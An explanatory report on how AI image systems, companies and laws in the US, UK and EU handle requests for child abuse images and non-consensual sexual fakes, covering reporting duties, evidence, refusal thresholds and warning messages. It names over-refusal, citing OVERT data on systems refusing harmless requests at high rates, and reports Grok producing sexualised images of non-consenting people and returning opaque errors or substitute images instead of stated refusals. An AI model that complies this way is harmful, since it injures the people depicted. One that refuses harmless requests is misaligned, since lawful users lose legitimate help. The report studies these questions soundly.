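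NCMEC now counts more than 400,000 reports for all of 2025, excluding Amazon's. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks this total down as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI use involving an abuse file, such as altering it, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| An attempt to generate abuse images by uploading a file and typing a prompt | More than 30,000 |
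| Abuse images in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI was involved, but the report did not explain how | More than 200,000 |

About 182,000 of these reports concern users who made, possessed or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. The figures have no separate category for users who typed a request but uploaded nothing. Such cases may be among the 200,000 unexplained reports, so the figures don't show how often refused text prompts reach the police.

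Companies also label AI-generated files poorly. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports they received. The companies that sent the reports had marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated, so the staff have to work out which of the other images may be synthetic.

### British and European rules

The *Online Safety Act 2023* contains a duty to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, the British body that deals with serious and organised crime. The duty covers search engines and services on which users share content with each other. Like section 2258A, it applies to material the company has detected. Foreign companies have to report only material linked to the UK, and are generally exempt if they already report it to a body such as NCMEC. It is unclear whether the duty was in force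 by December 2026.

Even once the duty is in force, it will not clearly cover private chatbots unless ministers use their new power to extend it. Until then, British police will mostly learn about these users from reports that American companies send to NCMEC, which passes them on to police around the world.

EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception that let messaging and email services scan voluntarily for child abuse material. In 2024 it extended the exception until 3 April 2026, and it is unclear whether another extension followed. The European Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022, but disputes over scanning private messages delayed it for years.

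The exception matters less to AI companies than to messaging services such as WhatsApp, because it concerns communication between people. A prompt to a chatbot is not a message to another person, so general data-protection law probably governs how companies screen it. A prompt to a chatbot inside a group chat is harder to classify, since it is also a message to everyone in the group.

The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This would cover an upload that appears to show a child being abused, but probably not a refused request for a picture of an invented child.

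### When a company's search counts as a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own servers, unless the company is acting as the government's agent. This helps explain why section 2258A requires companies to report but not to scan. If Congress ordered every company to search its users' files, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents and needed a warrant for each search.

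In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), Dropbox told NCMEC that a customer was storing CSAM on its servers. The customer, Adam Blocker, argued that NCMEC is effectively part of the government, so Dropbox's cooperation with it turned a private search into a government one. The Seventh Circuit was sceptical, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June*, and compared Dropbox to a courier that alerts the government to drugs in a parcel. But it ruled against Blocker without deciding that question, because he had effectively consented by accepting Dropbox's terms of service.

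The same reasoning would defeat many challenges by users of hosted AI models, provided the company's terms clearly allow it to monitor and report them. The rule is harsh because few people read such terms and those who object usually can't negotiate. Other courts may not follow it. According to a reply to a reader on the public defender's page, it may be inconsistent with *Chatrie*, a Supreme Court decision that protected phone location data even though a company such as Google held it.

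Even if the company's search was private, the police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed, because they can repeat a private search but not extend it. As the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin explains, federal appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies when software has matched a file's hash to that of a known abuse image. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits let the police open the file without a warrant. The Sixth reasoned that a reliable match makes the police virtually certain of what they will see. The Second and Ninth Circuits require a warrant, because opening the file reveals details that the company never saw.

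All of those cases involved known images. A newly generated picture has no earlier copy to match, so the company has to rely on a classifier's estimate or an employee's judgement. That makes the Sixth Circuit's argument much weaker for these pictures. Courts have let the police view a picture without a warrant if an employee had already viewed it. OpenAI recommends human review before reporting mainly to improve accuracy, but the review also makes the evidence easier to use in court.

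xAI's reports in the Pennsylvania case were automated. The defence may therefore ask whether anyone at xAI had looked at the 37 files, and whether detectives opened them before they had a warrant.

### Adult images and the stalled British inquiries

Neither the US nor the UK has a general duty to report someone who asks for a fake nude of an adult. Companies mostly just block such requests. In a letter published by the US senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for erotic images and checks uploads against hashes from NCMEC's Take It Down service. That service helps people remove sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18.

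A duty to report requests involving adults would be hard to design, again because of consent, since the police would receive reports about couples and performers as well as abusers. Companies could limit their reports to users who had written that the woman must not find out, or who had made repeated requests about the same person, but they would then have to read much more of what people type.

Without such reports, the police have to ask the company for data. According to IBTimes UK, several British investigations into Grok images have stalled, partly because the police have had trouble getting data from X. A British police force can't simply order an American company to hand over a user's messages, so this trouble doesn't show that X broke the law.

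An agreement between the UK and the US lets British authorities send orders directly to American companies, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Requesting or creating a fake intimate image of an adult carries a maximum of six months, so neither offence qualifies. For these offences, the police can ask the American authorities for help, which is often slow, or ask the company to cooperate voluntarily. US law generally allows the company to give foreign police basic account details but not the contents of private messages. Making an indecent image of a child carries up to ten years, so British authorities can send orders directly in those cases.

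Parliament could fix part of this by raising the maximum sentence for requests to three years, but that would be a severe step to take for quicker access to data. A narrower exception in the agreement for intimate image offences would be better, although the US would have to accept it.

### How long to keep prompts

A saved prompt can help convict a user, but it can also clear a user who asked for an innocent picture and received a nude. Suppliers may also need records to support the reasonable-steps defence.

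But people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. A survivor of child abuse may describe what happened to her, and a teenager may ask about his sexuality. Hackers could steal those conversations, employees could read them and the authorities could demand them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the contents of users' accounts and 620 for other data, such as account details. Those figures cover investigations of every kind.

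Automated checks also flag innocent people. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software had flagged the pictures as abuse. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals against account bans of all kinds in the first half of 2026 and overturned about 42,000 bans. How often a system raises false alarms depends partly on how rare real offenders are among its users.

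Data-protection law in the UK and the EU limits what companies can keep. They need a lawful reason to hold personal data, should collect no more than they need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Information about someone's sex life or suspected crimes gets extra protection. Under these rules, a company can keep a flagged request as evidence, but it is hard to justify keeping every user's prompts for years in case one proves useful.

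The law does not set a single retention period, and companies' policies differ. A company that reports a user in the US must keep the relevant data for a year and may keep it longer to combat child exploitation. If it doesn't report the user, section 2258A does not require it to keep anything. In England and Wales, a prosecution for requesting an adult image can begin up to three years after the offence, by which time the company may have deleted the only evidence. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted the logs it used to detect abuse by users of developers' software after 30 days, while Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

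A reasonable compromise would be for the company to delete ordinary prompts quickly and keep those that a human reviewer has confirmed as serious, with strict limits on who can read them. It could also keep statistics on what its filters blocked without recording who sent each prompt. That would be enough for much of its legal defence. Some evidence would still be lost, because a victim might come forward only after the company had deleted a prompt that no filter had flagged.

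Encryption could also prevent a company's staff from reading prompts. In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. An AI model has to process the prompt in readable form to answer it, but a company can run the model on sealed servers that its own staff can't inspect. Apple announced such a system in 2024. Automatic filters can still run on these servers, but human reviewers can't examine what the filters flag unless the company builds in a way to do so, which Section 2258A does not require.

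Nobody can report the user of a local model. The police may find him if he shares the pictures, as Anderegg allegedly did, or if they seize his computer for another reason. If the model refuses his request and he tells nobody, the police are very unlikely to find out.

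## How certain a system should be before it refuses

A hosted service has to answer a request within seconds, usually without knowing whether it is lawful. Refusing a lawful request fails a customer who has done nothing wrong, while complying with an unlawful one may harm the person depicted. The refusal threshold is the estimated probability of unlawful use above which a system refuses, and a developer can derive it from how harmful each mistake is.

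Call the cost of wrongly refusing R, the cost of wrongly complying H, and the probability that the request is unlawful p. Complying does harm only if the request is unlawful, so its expected cost is p × H. Refusing does harm only if the request is lawful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × R. Refusing is therefore the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to:

p > R / (R + H)

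If complying with an unlawful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a lawful one, a system should refuse any request that has at least a 1% chance of being unlawful. A developer who adopts this threshold accepts refusing up to 99 lawful requests to stop one unlawful image. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

These numbers are judgements, because nobody can measure the humiliation of a fake nude in the same units as the annoyance of a refused birthday card. The formula still helps two people who disagree about a refusal work out whether they disagree about the probability or about how bad each mistake would be.

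Strictly, H should include only the harm that refusing prevents. If half the people a chatbot refuses get the image from a nudifier app instead, refusing prevents only half the harm, and the threshold rises to about 2%. But a company has good reason not to reduce H this way, since every supplier could then excuse itself by saying that users would go to another.

### A fixed rule for sexual images of children

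Developers generally prohibit sexual content involving children outright, as OpenAI does, instead of running this calculation. The formula would give nearly the same result. An image generator has almost no lawful reason to make such pictures, so R and the threshold are both close to zero.

A fixed rule that ignores the user's purpose is also harder to manipulate. If the system weighed purpose, an offender could try to mislead it by inventing a legitimate one, such as research or a police investigation. The rule also protects the company, which could otherwise commit a serious crime because the system slightly misjudged a user's purpose.

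Under the fixed rule, the system doesn't have to judge why a user wants a picture, but it still has to judge what the picture would show. A parent who asks for a brighter version of a photograph of a toddler in a paddling pool is making a lawful request that a filter may misclassify. Wrongly refusing would deny the parent legitimate help, so the developer still has to choose a threshold of certainty for refusal, though a very low one.

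### Refusing, reviewing and reporting

Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts, of which 100 are unlawful, and has a very good filter that catches 99% of the unlawful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would flag 99 unlawful prompts and about 10,000 lawful ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Because lawful prompts outnumber unlawful ones by about 100,000 to one, even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

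The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unlawful requests are. If a tenth of prompts were unlawful, as might happen on a service that has become known for digitally undressing people, 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

Refusing all 10,100 prompts may be tolerable, because it inconveniences one in a thousand lawful users, and most of them can rephrase and try again. With R at 1 and H at 99, the filter does about as much harm (roughly 10,000 units) as it prevents (roughly 9,800). The filter is clearly worth having for images of children, where H is much higher.

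Reporting all 10,100 users to the police would be indefensible, because about 10,000 of them have done nothing wrong. The same formula applies to reporting, but with different harms to weigh. If a false report does as much harm as a missed offender, the company should report only when it thinks the user is more likely guilty than not. However, US law limits the company's choice by requiring a report once a provider knows of an apparent child pornography offence.

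Human review falls between the two. It takes staff time, exposes employees to disturbing material and intrudes on the user's privacy, but by itself it doesn't close an innocent user's account or start a police investigation. Reviewing 10,100 prompts at a minute each would take about 168 hours. If the reviewers recognised every unlawful prompt and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the lawful ones, they would pass on 199 cases, and about half of those users would be innocent.

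A second flag on the same account is much stronger evidence than the first. If the filter's mistakes were independent, and a user's two prompts were either both lawful or both unlawful, a second flag would raise the probability of guilt from 1% to about 91%. But the mistakes aren't independent, because a nurse or novelist whose work is wrongly flagged once will probably be flagged again. Repetition is still a sensible reason to look more closely.

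Better filters make all of these choices easier. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI released a classifier for abusive images in November 2026 and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That makes each flag about twice as likely to be right. At fal, a company that tested the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. That rate is impressive for new images, but a company that automatically reported every high-confidence flag would still send the police many mistakes.

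### How liability changes the costs

Making users liable for requests affects the calculation in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

If the law deters people, fewer prompts will be unlawful. In the example above, if unlawful prompts fell from 100 to 50, the filter would flag almost as many prompts as before, but only about 0.5% of those flags would be correct. The service would be safer, but p would be lower and the threshold would stay the same.

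The supplier's legal risk raises H. A company that wrongly complies with a request may now face prosecution under the English image-generator offence or a fine under the EU ban, and it may have to prove that it took all reasonable steps. Civil claims such as Jess Asato's add to the risk. If these risks doubled H from 99 to 198, the threshold for refusing would fall from 1% to about 0.5%.

Where asking is a crime, wrongly flagging a user can do more harm than denying him a picture, since the company may keep his prompt and later hand it over as evidence. If that made a mistaken flag five times as harmful, the threshold for refusing would rise from 1% to nearly 5%, and the system would let through more unlawful requests. The company can avoid this by deciding whether to refuse a prompt separately from whether to keep or report it. If most refusals leave no lasting record against the user, R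 stays low and the system can refuse readily, while the extra harm affects only the decision to keep or report.

Making users criminally liable is unlikely to let developers refuse less often. If 20 in 100 requests of some type are unlawful, the law would have to deter more than 19 of those 20 people to bring the probability that a request is unlawful below 1%, where a developer could safely start complying. An offence with no reported convictions is very unlikely to do that. Punishing the user also doesn't reduce the harm to the woman in the picture, which makes up most of H.

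The opposite criticism, that liability leads to over-refusal (declining lawful and harmless requests), is more plausible, but mainly when the supplier is liable. A company pays the fines if it complies too often, but its users bear most of the harm if it refuses too often. Suppose a wrongful refusal causes a loss of 1 to the user but only 0.1 to the company, in lost business. With H still at 99, a company that considered only its own losses would refuse at a probability of about 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold it should use. Liability that falls only on the user doesn't have this effect, because the company pays nothing extra when it complies.

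No study appears to have compared refusal rates before and after a request offence took effect, but existing measurements show that some systems refused far too little and others far too much.

### What image systems refuse in practice

On 3 February 2026, three days before the English offences came into force, Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. It describes a test that nine reporters ran on Grok after X had announced its restrictions. The reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

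The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, a reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 of the 45, that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. When one reporter said that a colleague had been abused as a child, Grok went on to produce more humiliating pictures of him.

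In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced 29 sexualised images from 43 prompts. The rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance, and The Independent notes that Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. When Grok did not comply, it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others, it gave no reply, showed a generic error or generated an image of somebody else.

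The reporters also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time.

These were easy cases for a refusal threshold. Consent is usually the hardest thing to estimate about a sexual image of an adult, and here the user had said that the person hadn't agreed. A system would comply only if its developer gave the harm almost no weight or if it didn't take account of what the user had written. But the reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, so some of the pictures, such as those of people in bikinis, were probably outside the English offences. Every prompt also ruled out consent, so the rivals' perfect record doesn't show how they treat users who have permission.

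The best evidence on how often systems wrongly refuse harmless requests comes from *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It tested five image systems, including two versions of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, on picture requests that sound risky but are harmless. A language model wrote the requests, which covered nine categories such as violence, privacy and sexual content. The average refusal rate ranged from 2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 52% for DALL-E 3 on the ChatGPT website. *OVERT* also included a harmful counterpart for each request, and counted a response as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

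| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 (ChatGPT website) | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 (developers' version) | 34% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 39.7% |

Across all categories, systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness.

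The trade-off looks easier to avoid for sexual content. Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless requests as the developers' version of DALL-E 3, but did better on only one harmful request out of about 200. Even if wrongly complying is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if more than 40% of such requests were harmful. A difference of one request is too small to rely on, but the comparison suggests that much over-refusal comes from crude filters, which a developer can improve without making the system less safe.

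For requests about illegal activity, two of the systems refused harmless requests *more* often than harmful ones, which suggests that they reacted to alarming words and gave too little weight to what the picture would show. The researchers also rewrote harmless requests in milder language. For sexual content, this cut refusals on the ChatGPT website from 36.5% to 7%, but Imagen 3 still refused about 50%. About a third of the rewritten requests no longer meant the same thing.

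Ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful refusals than this, because the researchers kept requests that another model tended to refuse. Developers have also since replaced these systems. But the study shows that over-refusal was common by May 2025, before the English request offence became law, so that offence can't have caused it. Companies facing much the same laws also made very different choices. The explicit fakes that IBTimes UK reported on xAI's platform in June 2026 suggest that liability has not made every company cautious since then, although some of the fakes may be older than the law.

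### What a refusal should say

A refusal also gives the company a chance to influence what the user does next. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from search engines and pornography sites, where people look for existing CSAM.

In February 2021 the pornography site Pornhub began showing a warning to UK users whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that offered to put them in touch with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a University of Tasmania report, evaluated both. Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times in roughly 18 months, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats with the helpline.

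Those are tiny fractions, but the warning was also meant to stop people searching, and the results look better on that measure. About 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. The share of searches that triggered a warning also fell over the period. It was 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when the site had temporarily switched it off.

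It is unclear how much of this the warnings caused. The researchers had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't tell how many people would have searched only once anyway. Because they counted sessions rather than people, one man using two devices could look like two men who stopped. Some users may have searched elsewhere. Interest in the help offered also faded, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

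A larger study at Google, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), had a comparison group. In February 2025, Google redesigned the warning it shows above search results to give more prominence to the consequences and to sources of help. The study compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new warning with about 372,000 in five countries that had no warning. The redesign reduced the share of users who searched for such material again in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. The nine countries already had an older warning, so this figure measures the benefit of better wording and design, and the effect of having any warning could be larger. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to help.

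People on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides users' identities, clicked on help resources far more often. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested nine messages on a dark web search engine. The share of warnings that led to a click rose from 8.73% before the experiment to 15.67% during it. The layout may explain part of that rise, since the new pages also put the link to the self-help programme first. But on some days the site assigned messages at random, and every message with a persuasive theme did better than a neutral one. Messages about the harm done to children worked best. Threats of arrest are less convincing to users who believe nobody can trace them.

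Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. Respondents may have exaggerated, and the figure may include people who only reflected on their behaviour, which is much easier than changing it.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs Stop It Now, recommends that a warning make four points: the conduct is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences, and help is available. In *Trigger for change* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026), the charity estimates that technology companies showed its warnings 70 million times in 2024 and 2025, and that about 1% led to a click. The charity goes too far in treating each warning as an attempt to reach illegal material, because Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that Google's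 warning also appears for people looking up a news story.

A false alarm matters more when the refusal carries a warning. Some people who called Stop It Now after seeing the Pornhub message were panicking that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. If only 1% of a filter's flags are correct, 99 innocent people would receive a stern accusation for every offender. The wording should therefore depend on how certain the system is. When it is unsure, it can state the rule without accusing anyone, for instance by saying that it doesn't make sexual images of children and giving a link for anyone worried about their own or someone else's behaviour. It can add the warning about consequences if the evidence is stronger or the user tries again.

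When a system refuses to make fake nudes of adults, it should at least tell the user that the problem is consent, as ChatGPT did in the Reuters test. Generic errors like those Grok often gave confuse honest users and encourage dishonest ones to try again. Naming the rule is enough, since explaining which words triggered the filter would mostly help people get around it. Where asking is itself an offence, the system can tell the user that too, though someone who learns he may already have committed a crime might be too frightened to seek help. None of these studies tested warnings about images of adults.

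Some people who trigger a filter are victims, such as a child who says that sexual images of them are on the platform. Replying to that child with a standard warning to offenders would be cruel. OpenAI advises developers whose services are open to children to direct the child to services that can help remove the images, such as Report Remove in the UK.

AI companies have begun to use these messages. In May 2026, Q Radio's *More than 70 million warnings sent to people* listed ChatGPT among the services that showed the Foundation's warnings. OpenAI announced its 24-hour pauses six months later. No AI service appears to have published results yet. Before their project ends in June 2027, Smith and colleagues plan to show users of an AI service different versions of a warning at random and compare what the users do next.

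## Requests whose purpose is unclear

A user uploads a photograph of a woman on a beach and asks an image generator for a topless version. The system may not be able to determine who she is, how old she is, whether she agreed or why the user wants the picture. It has to assess all four before it can estimate how likely the request is to be unlawful. The table shows how much each matters under the law of England and Wales, and what a hosted system can find out about it.

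| What is uncertain | Does it decide whether the request is lawful? | What the system can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Who the picture shows | For adults, yes, because the person must be real and not the user. For realistic images of children, no | A name or a photograph, but rarely whether the photograph shows the user |
| How old the person looks | Yes, because it determines whether the much stricter law on children applies | The picture itself |
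| Whether the person consents | For adults, yes. For children, no | What the user says |
| Why the user asks | Rarely | What the user says |

Apparent age is the easiest of these for a system to judge, because the test in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* depends on the overall impression the picture gives. Typing that a childlike figure is 25 does not change that impression. Actual age still matters under US federal law on altered pictures of real children, and a 16-year-old girl can look 20. A system that recognises a child actor's name should therefore refuse the request, however old she would look in the picture.

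A model may recognise a celebrity, but it may be unable to tell whether a photograph shows the user, a stranger or a person who does not exist. The cautious course is to treat every realistic portrait as showing a real person other than the user.

The user's purpose matters least under section 66F, the English request offence, where it is relevant mainly to the defence of reasonable excuse. The reasons users give for requesting fake images of adults therefore make little legal difference, and the system can't determine the fact that matters most. Purpose matters more when a system answers in text, because a legitimate reason can excuse possessing guidance about child abuse.

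### What four companies publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. This comparison uses the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists none to the rules on sexual content or unclear intent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. xAI's rules now appear as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective from 14 August. For Google, the comparison uses the December 2024 version of the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

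| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about adults | No erotica, except where a context such as art, science or news makes it appropriate | No explicit content | None made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for art, education and similar purposes | No general ban |
| Real people | A "hard line" against sexual deepfakes | No non-consensual intimate images, or tools for making them | No non-consensual intimate images | No undressing real people or putting them in a sexual context |
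| Minors | No sexual content, fictional or real | No sexualisation, even in fiction or role play | No child sexual abuse or exploitation | No sexualising or exploiting children |
| Unclear intent | Usually assume the best and comply | No rule in this policy | No rule in this policy | No rule in this policy |

OpenAI wrote its document mainly for its models, while the other three companies wrote theirs for users, so a company's systems may be stricter than its policy. For example, Anthropic warns users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

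xAI's wording on real people is in one way the strictest of the four, because it has no exception for consent. But the policy lists undressing someone as an example of violating that person's privacy, so a woman who wanted such a picture of herself could argue that the rule was not meant to cover her request.

Anthropic addresses unclear intent in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which instructs the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across that group. This is close to reasoning with a refusal threshold.

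OpenAI tells its models to assume, in most cases, that a user means well, unless another rule forbids the response. That assumption therefore cannot override the ban on sexual content involving minors. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should answer, because the question alone does not suggest that anyone is building a bomb. If the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives for it, the model should refuse to do the same calculation.

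xAI also told Grok to presume good faith, but it did so in rules about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The instructions, which Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* quoted in January 2026, forbade helping anyone who "clearly" intended to create such material. They also told the model to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, because the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. That is true, since a 19-year-old is a teenager. But a sexual image of an apparent child is unlawful whatever the user intended, so a system gains nothing by giving him the benefit of the doubt. It should resolve doubts about age by refusing.

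Three victims sued xAI in March 2026 after people used Grok to make CSAM from the victims' photographs. Their complaint relies partly on this instruction, according to *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026), a statement from their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser.

Lawyers for the MP Jess Asato make a related claim about adults. According to GDN Online, they cite an instruction that there were "no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". On its face, this would not have permitted the images of Asato, who is a real person. Her lawyers also quote a broader instruction that lifted restrictions on adult sexual content and was not limited to fiction. The narrower instruction is still risky because it relies on the model first establishing that the person is both fictional and an adult. If a user uploads a photograph of a real person and calls the scene a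 story, the model has to distinguish the real person from the invented scene.

According to JURIST, Asato claims that one video included details nobody had requested, such as men pulling up her clothing. If she proves this, xAI can't blame those details on a user who abused its trust.

xAI still relies partly on visible intent. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June and concerned mainly with weapons, the company describes its most basic safeguard as training models to decline requests "showing clear intent" to commit crimes. That standard works badly for fake nudes. A man who wants one of his colleague only has to upload her photograph and ask, without revealing any intention to harm her.

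Published instructions are also weak evidence of what a system does. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* argues that a safety assessment has to examine a system's outputs. Reuters did this by testing Grok after X announced its restrictions.

### Judging the content or the purpose

A system can avoid most of these doubts by judging a request only by what the finished picture would show. X's January 2026 ban on editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing worked this way and applied even to paying users, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. Under such a rule, users gain nothing by lying about consent or purpose, and honest users can learn what the service will not do.

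However, the rule treats very different people alike. A swimwear company that wants to change the colour of a bikini on a model it has hired gets the same refusal as a man harassing a stranger. A content rule also works poorly for text. A detective, a worried parent and an offender might all ask how adults gain children's trust online, and an answer can help the first two without helping the third.

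A system that took purpose into account would serve more honest users, but users can easily lie about their purpose. Under OpenAI's rule on political persuasion, its models should not tailor political arguments to a particular person, even when a user asks them to change his own mind, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A user could just as easily pretend to be the woman in a photograph, or to have her permission.

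Some user statements are more credible than others. A user who writes that a woman has not agreed has no obvious reason to lie, since the admission makes a refusal more likely, whereas a user who writes that she has agreed gains something by saying so. Users' statements should therefore make a system stricter more readily than they make it more permissive.

Either approach can make more mistakes about some people than others. A content filter, for example, has to judge people's bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2024 that age-estimation programs almost always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's. The Guardian reported in 2023 that commercial image filters rated photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. A filter may therefore refuse the same ordinary edit more often for a small or young-looking adult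 than for other people.

A system that weighs stated purposes also has to judge how people write. It is likely to favour people who can describe a respectable job in fluent English, and may favour experienced liars, over a frightened teenager or a survivor who uses blunt words for what happened to her. Developers can measure this by sending the same request in different styles and comparing the refusals. They can also test an image filter on ordinary photographs of many different adults.

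The case for judging content alone is stronger for sexual images of real people and of people who appear to be children. The harm is serious, a stated purpose rarely makes such an image lawful, and the system can't check consent. Context is more useful for text, where the system can often write an answer that is safe whoever is asking.

### Questions and other responses

An AI system should comply when the result would be lawful and harmless no matter who asked for it. It can sometimes comply in part when the forbidden part is easy to separate. For example, if a user asks it to change a portrait's background and remove the person's clothes, it can change only the background.

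A plain refusal is quick and hard to misunderstand, but it gives an honest user nothing. An offer of help is easy to add, and it matters most when the user may be a victim or may be worried about his own behaviour.

Human review is too slow for most requests and has limited value even when there is time for it. A reviewer checking a prompt for a fake nude has the same photograph and claim of consent that the model received, and can't contact the woman to verify it. Reviewers can help more with judging apparent age, assessing long conversations and deciding whether to report a user.

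The remaining option is to ask the user a question such as "Has she agreed to this?" The answer can't verify consent, since a man who wants a fake nude of his colleague will say yes. But the question can affect whether his belief in her consent was reasonable. Typing "yes" to a chatbot doesn't make that belief more reasonable, but if the question prompts him to message her and she agrees, the belief becomes much easier to defend.

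His answer can also become evidence. If he replies that she doesn't know, he has recorded that he had no reasonable belief in her consent. If he falsely says she agreed, that could also count against him, because it suggests he understood why her consent mattered.

The company takes on risks by asking whether the person depicted has agreed. If it accepts a bare yes, the question is little more than a formality. If the user admits that she hasn't agreed and the system makes the picture anyway, the company's own records will show that it had been told. And if the company intends to refuse whatever the user answers, stating the rule is fairer than inviting him to incriminate himself.

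OpenAI goes further and instructs its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, it considers it a mistake to ask whether the user really plans to build one. The instruction covers intent, whereas consent is a fact about somebody else. But the same objection applies to asking about either, because the people who most need to be stopped will lie.

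Questions are more useful for finding out what the user wants than for finding out why they want it. If someone asks for a "summer version" of a family portrait, the system can ask whether that means a sunny garden or lighter colours. Either answer leads to a harmless picture, so the user would gain nothing by lying.

### Hard cases

Suppose a woman who has had a breast removed uploads a photograph of herself and asks how she might look after reconstruction. She commits no offence under section 66F, which covers only images of "another person". But a general chatbot can't confirm that the user is the woman in the photograph, so it should decline to make the picture, explain why, and offer to describe the surgical options or prepare questions for her surgeon. A specialist medical service that has checked her identity and age could reasonably make it. Ordinary edits to her face, background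 or lighting need no such check.

Suppose a man asks an AI system for a nude image of his girlfriend and says she has agreed. Whether the system should make it depends on her consent to this request, and the system has only his word for that. If it can't confirm with her directly, it should refuse without suggesting that he is lying. A service that allows such images could instead ask her to confirm through her own account, with a live check that she is the person in the photograph. She should also be able to withdraw her permission there.

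Another user wants a sexual picture of an invented character whom he describes as a youthful adult. No real person's consent is at stake, so the decision depends on how old she would look. Many adults look young, so the word "youthful" does not prove that he wants a child, but it also doesn't ensure that the picture will look like an adult. A mainstream service that bans explicit images can refuse without settling the matter. One that allows them should make the character look unmistakably adult, check the finished picture and discard it if there is any real doubt. Software will not catch every failure. In a test by the company SafetyKit, OpenAI's new classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, according to Newsroom America.

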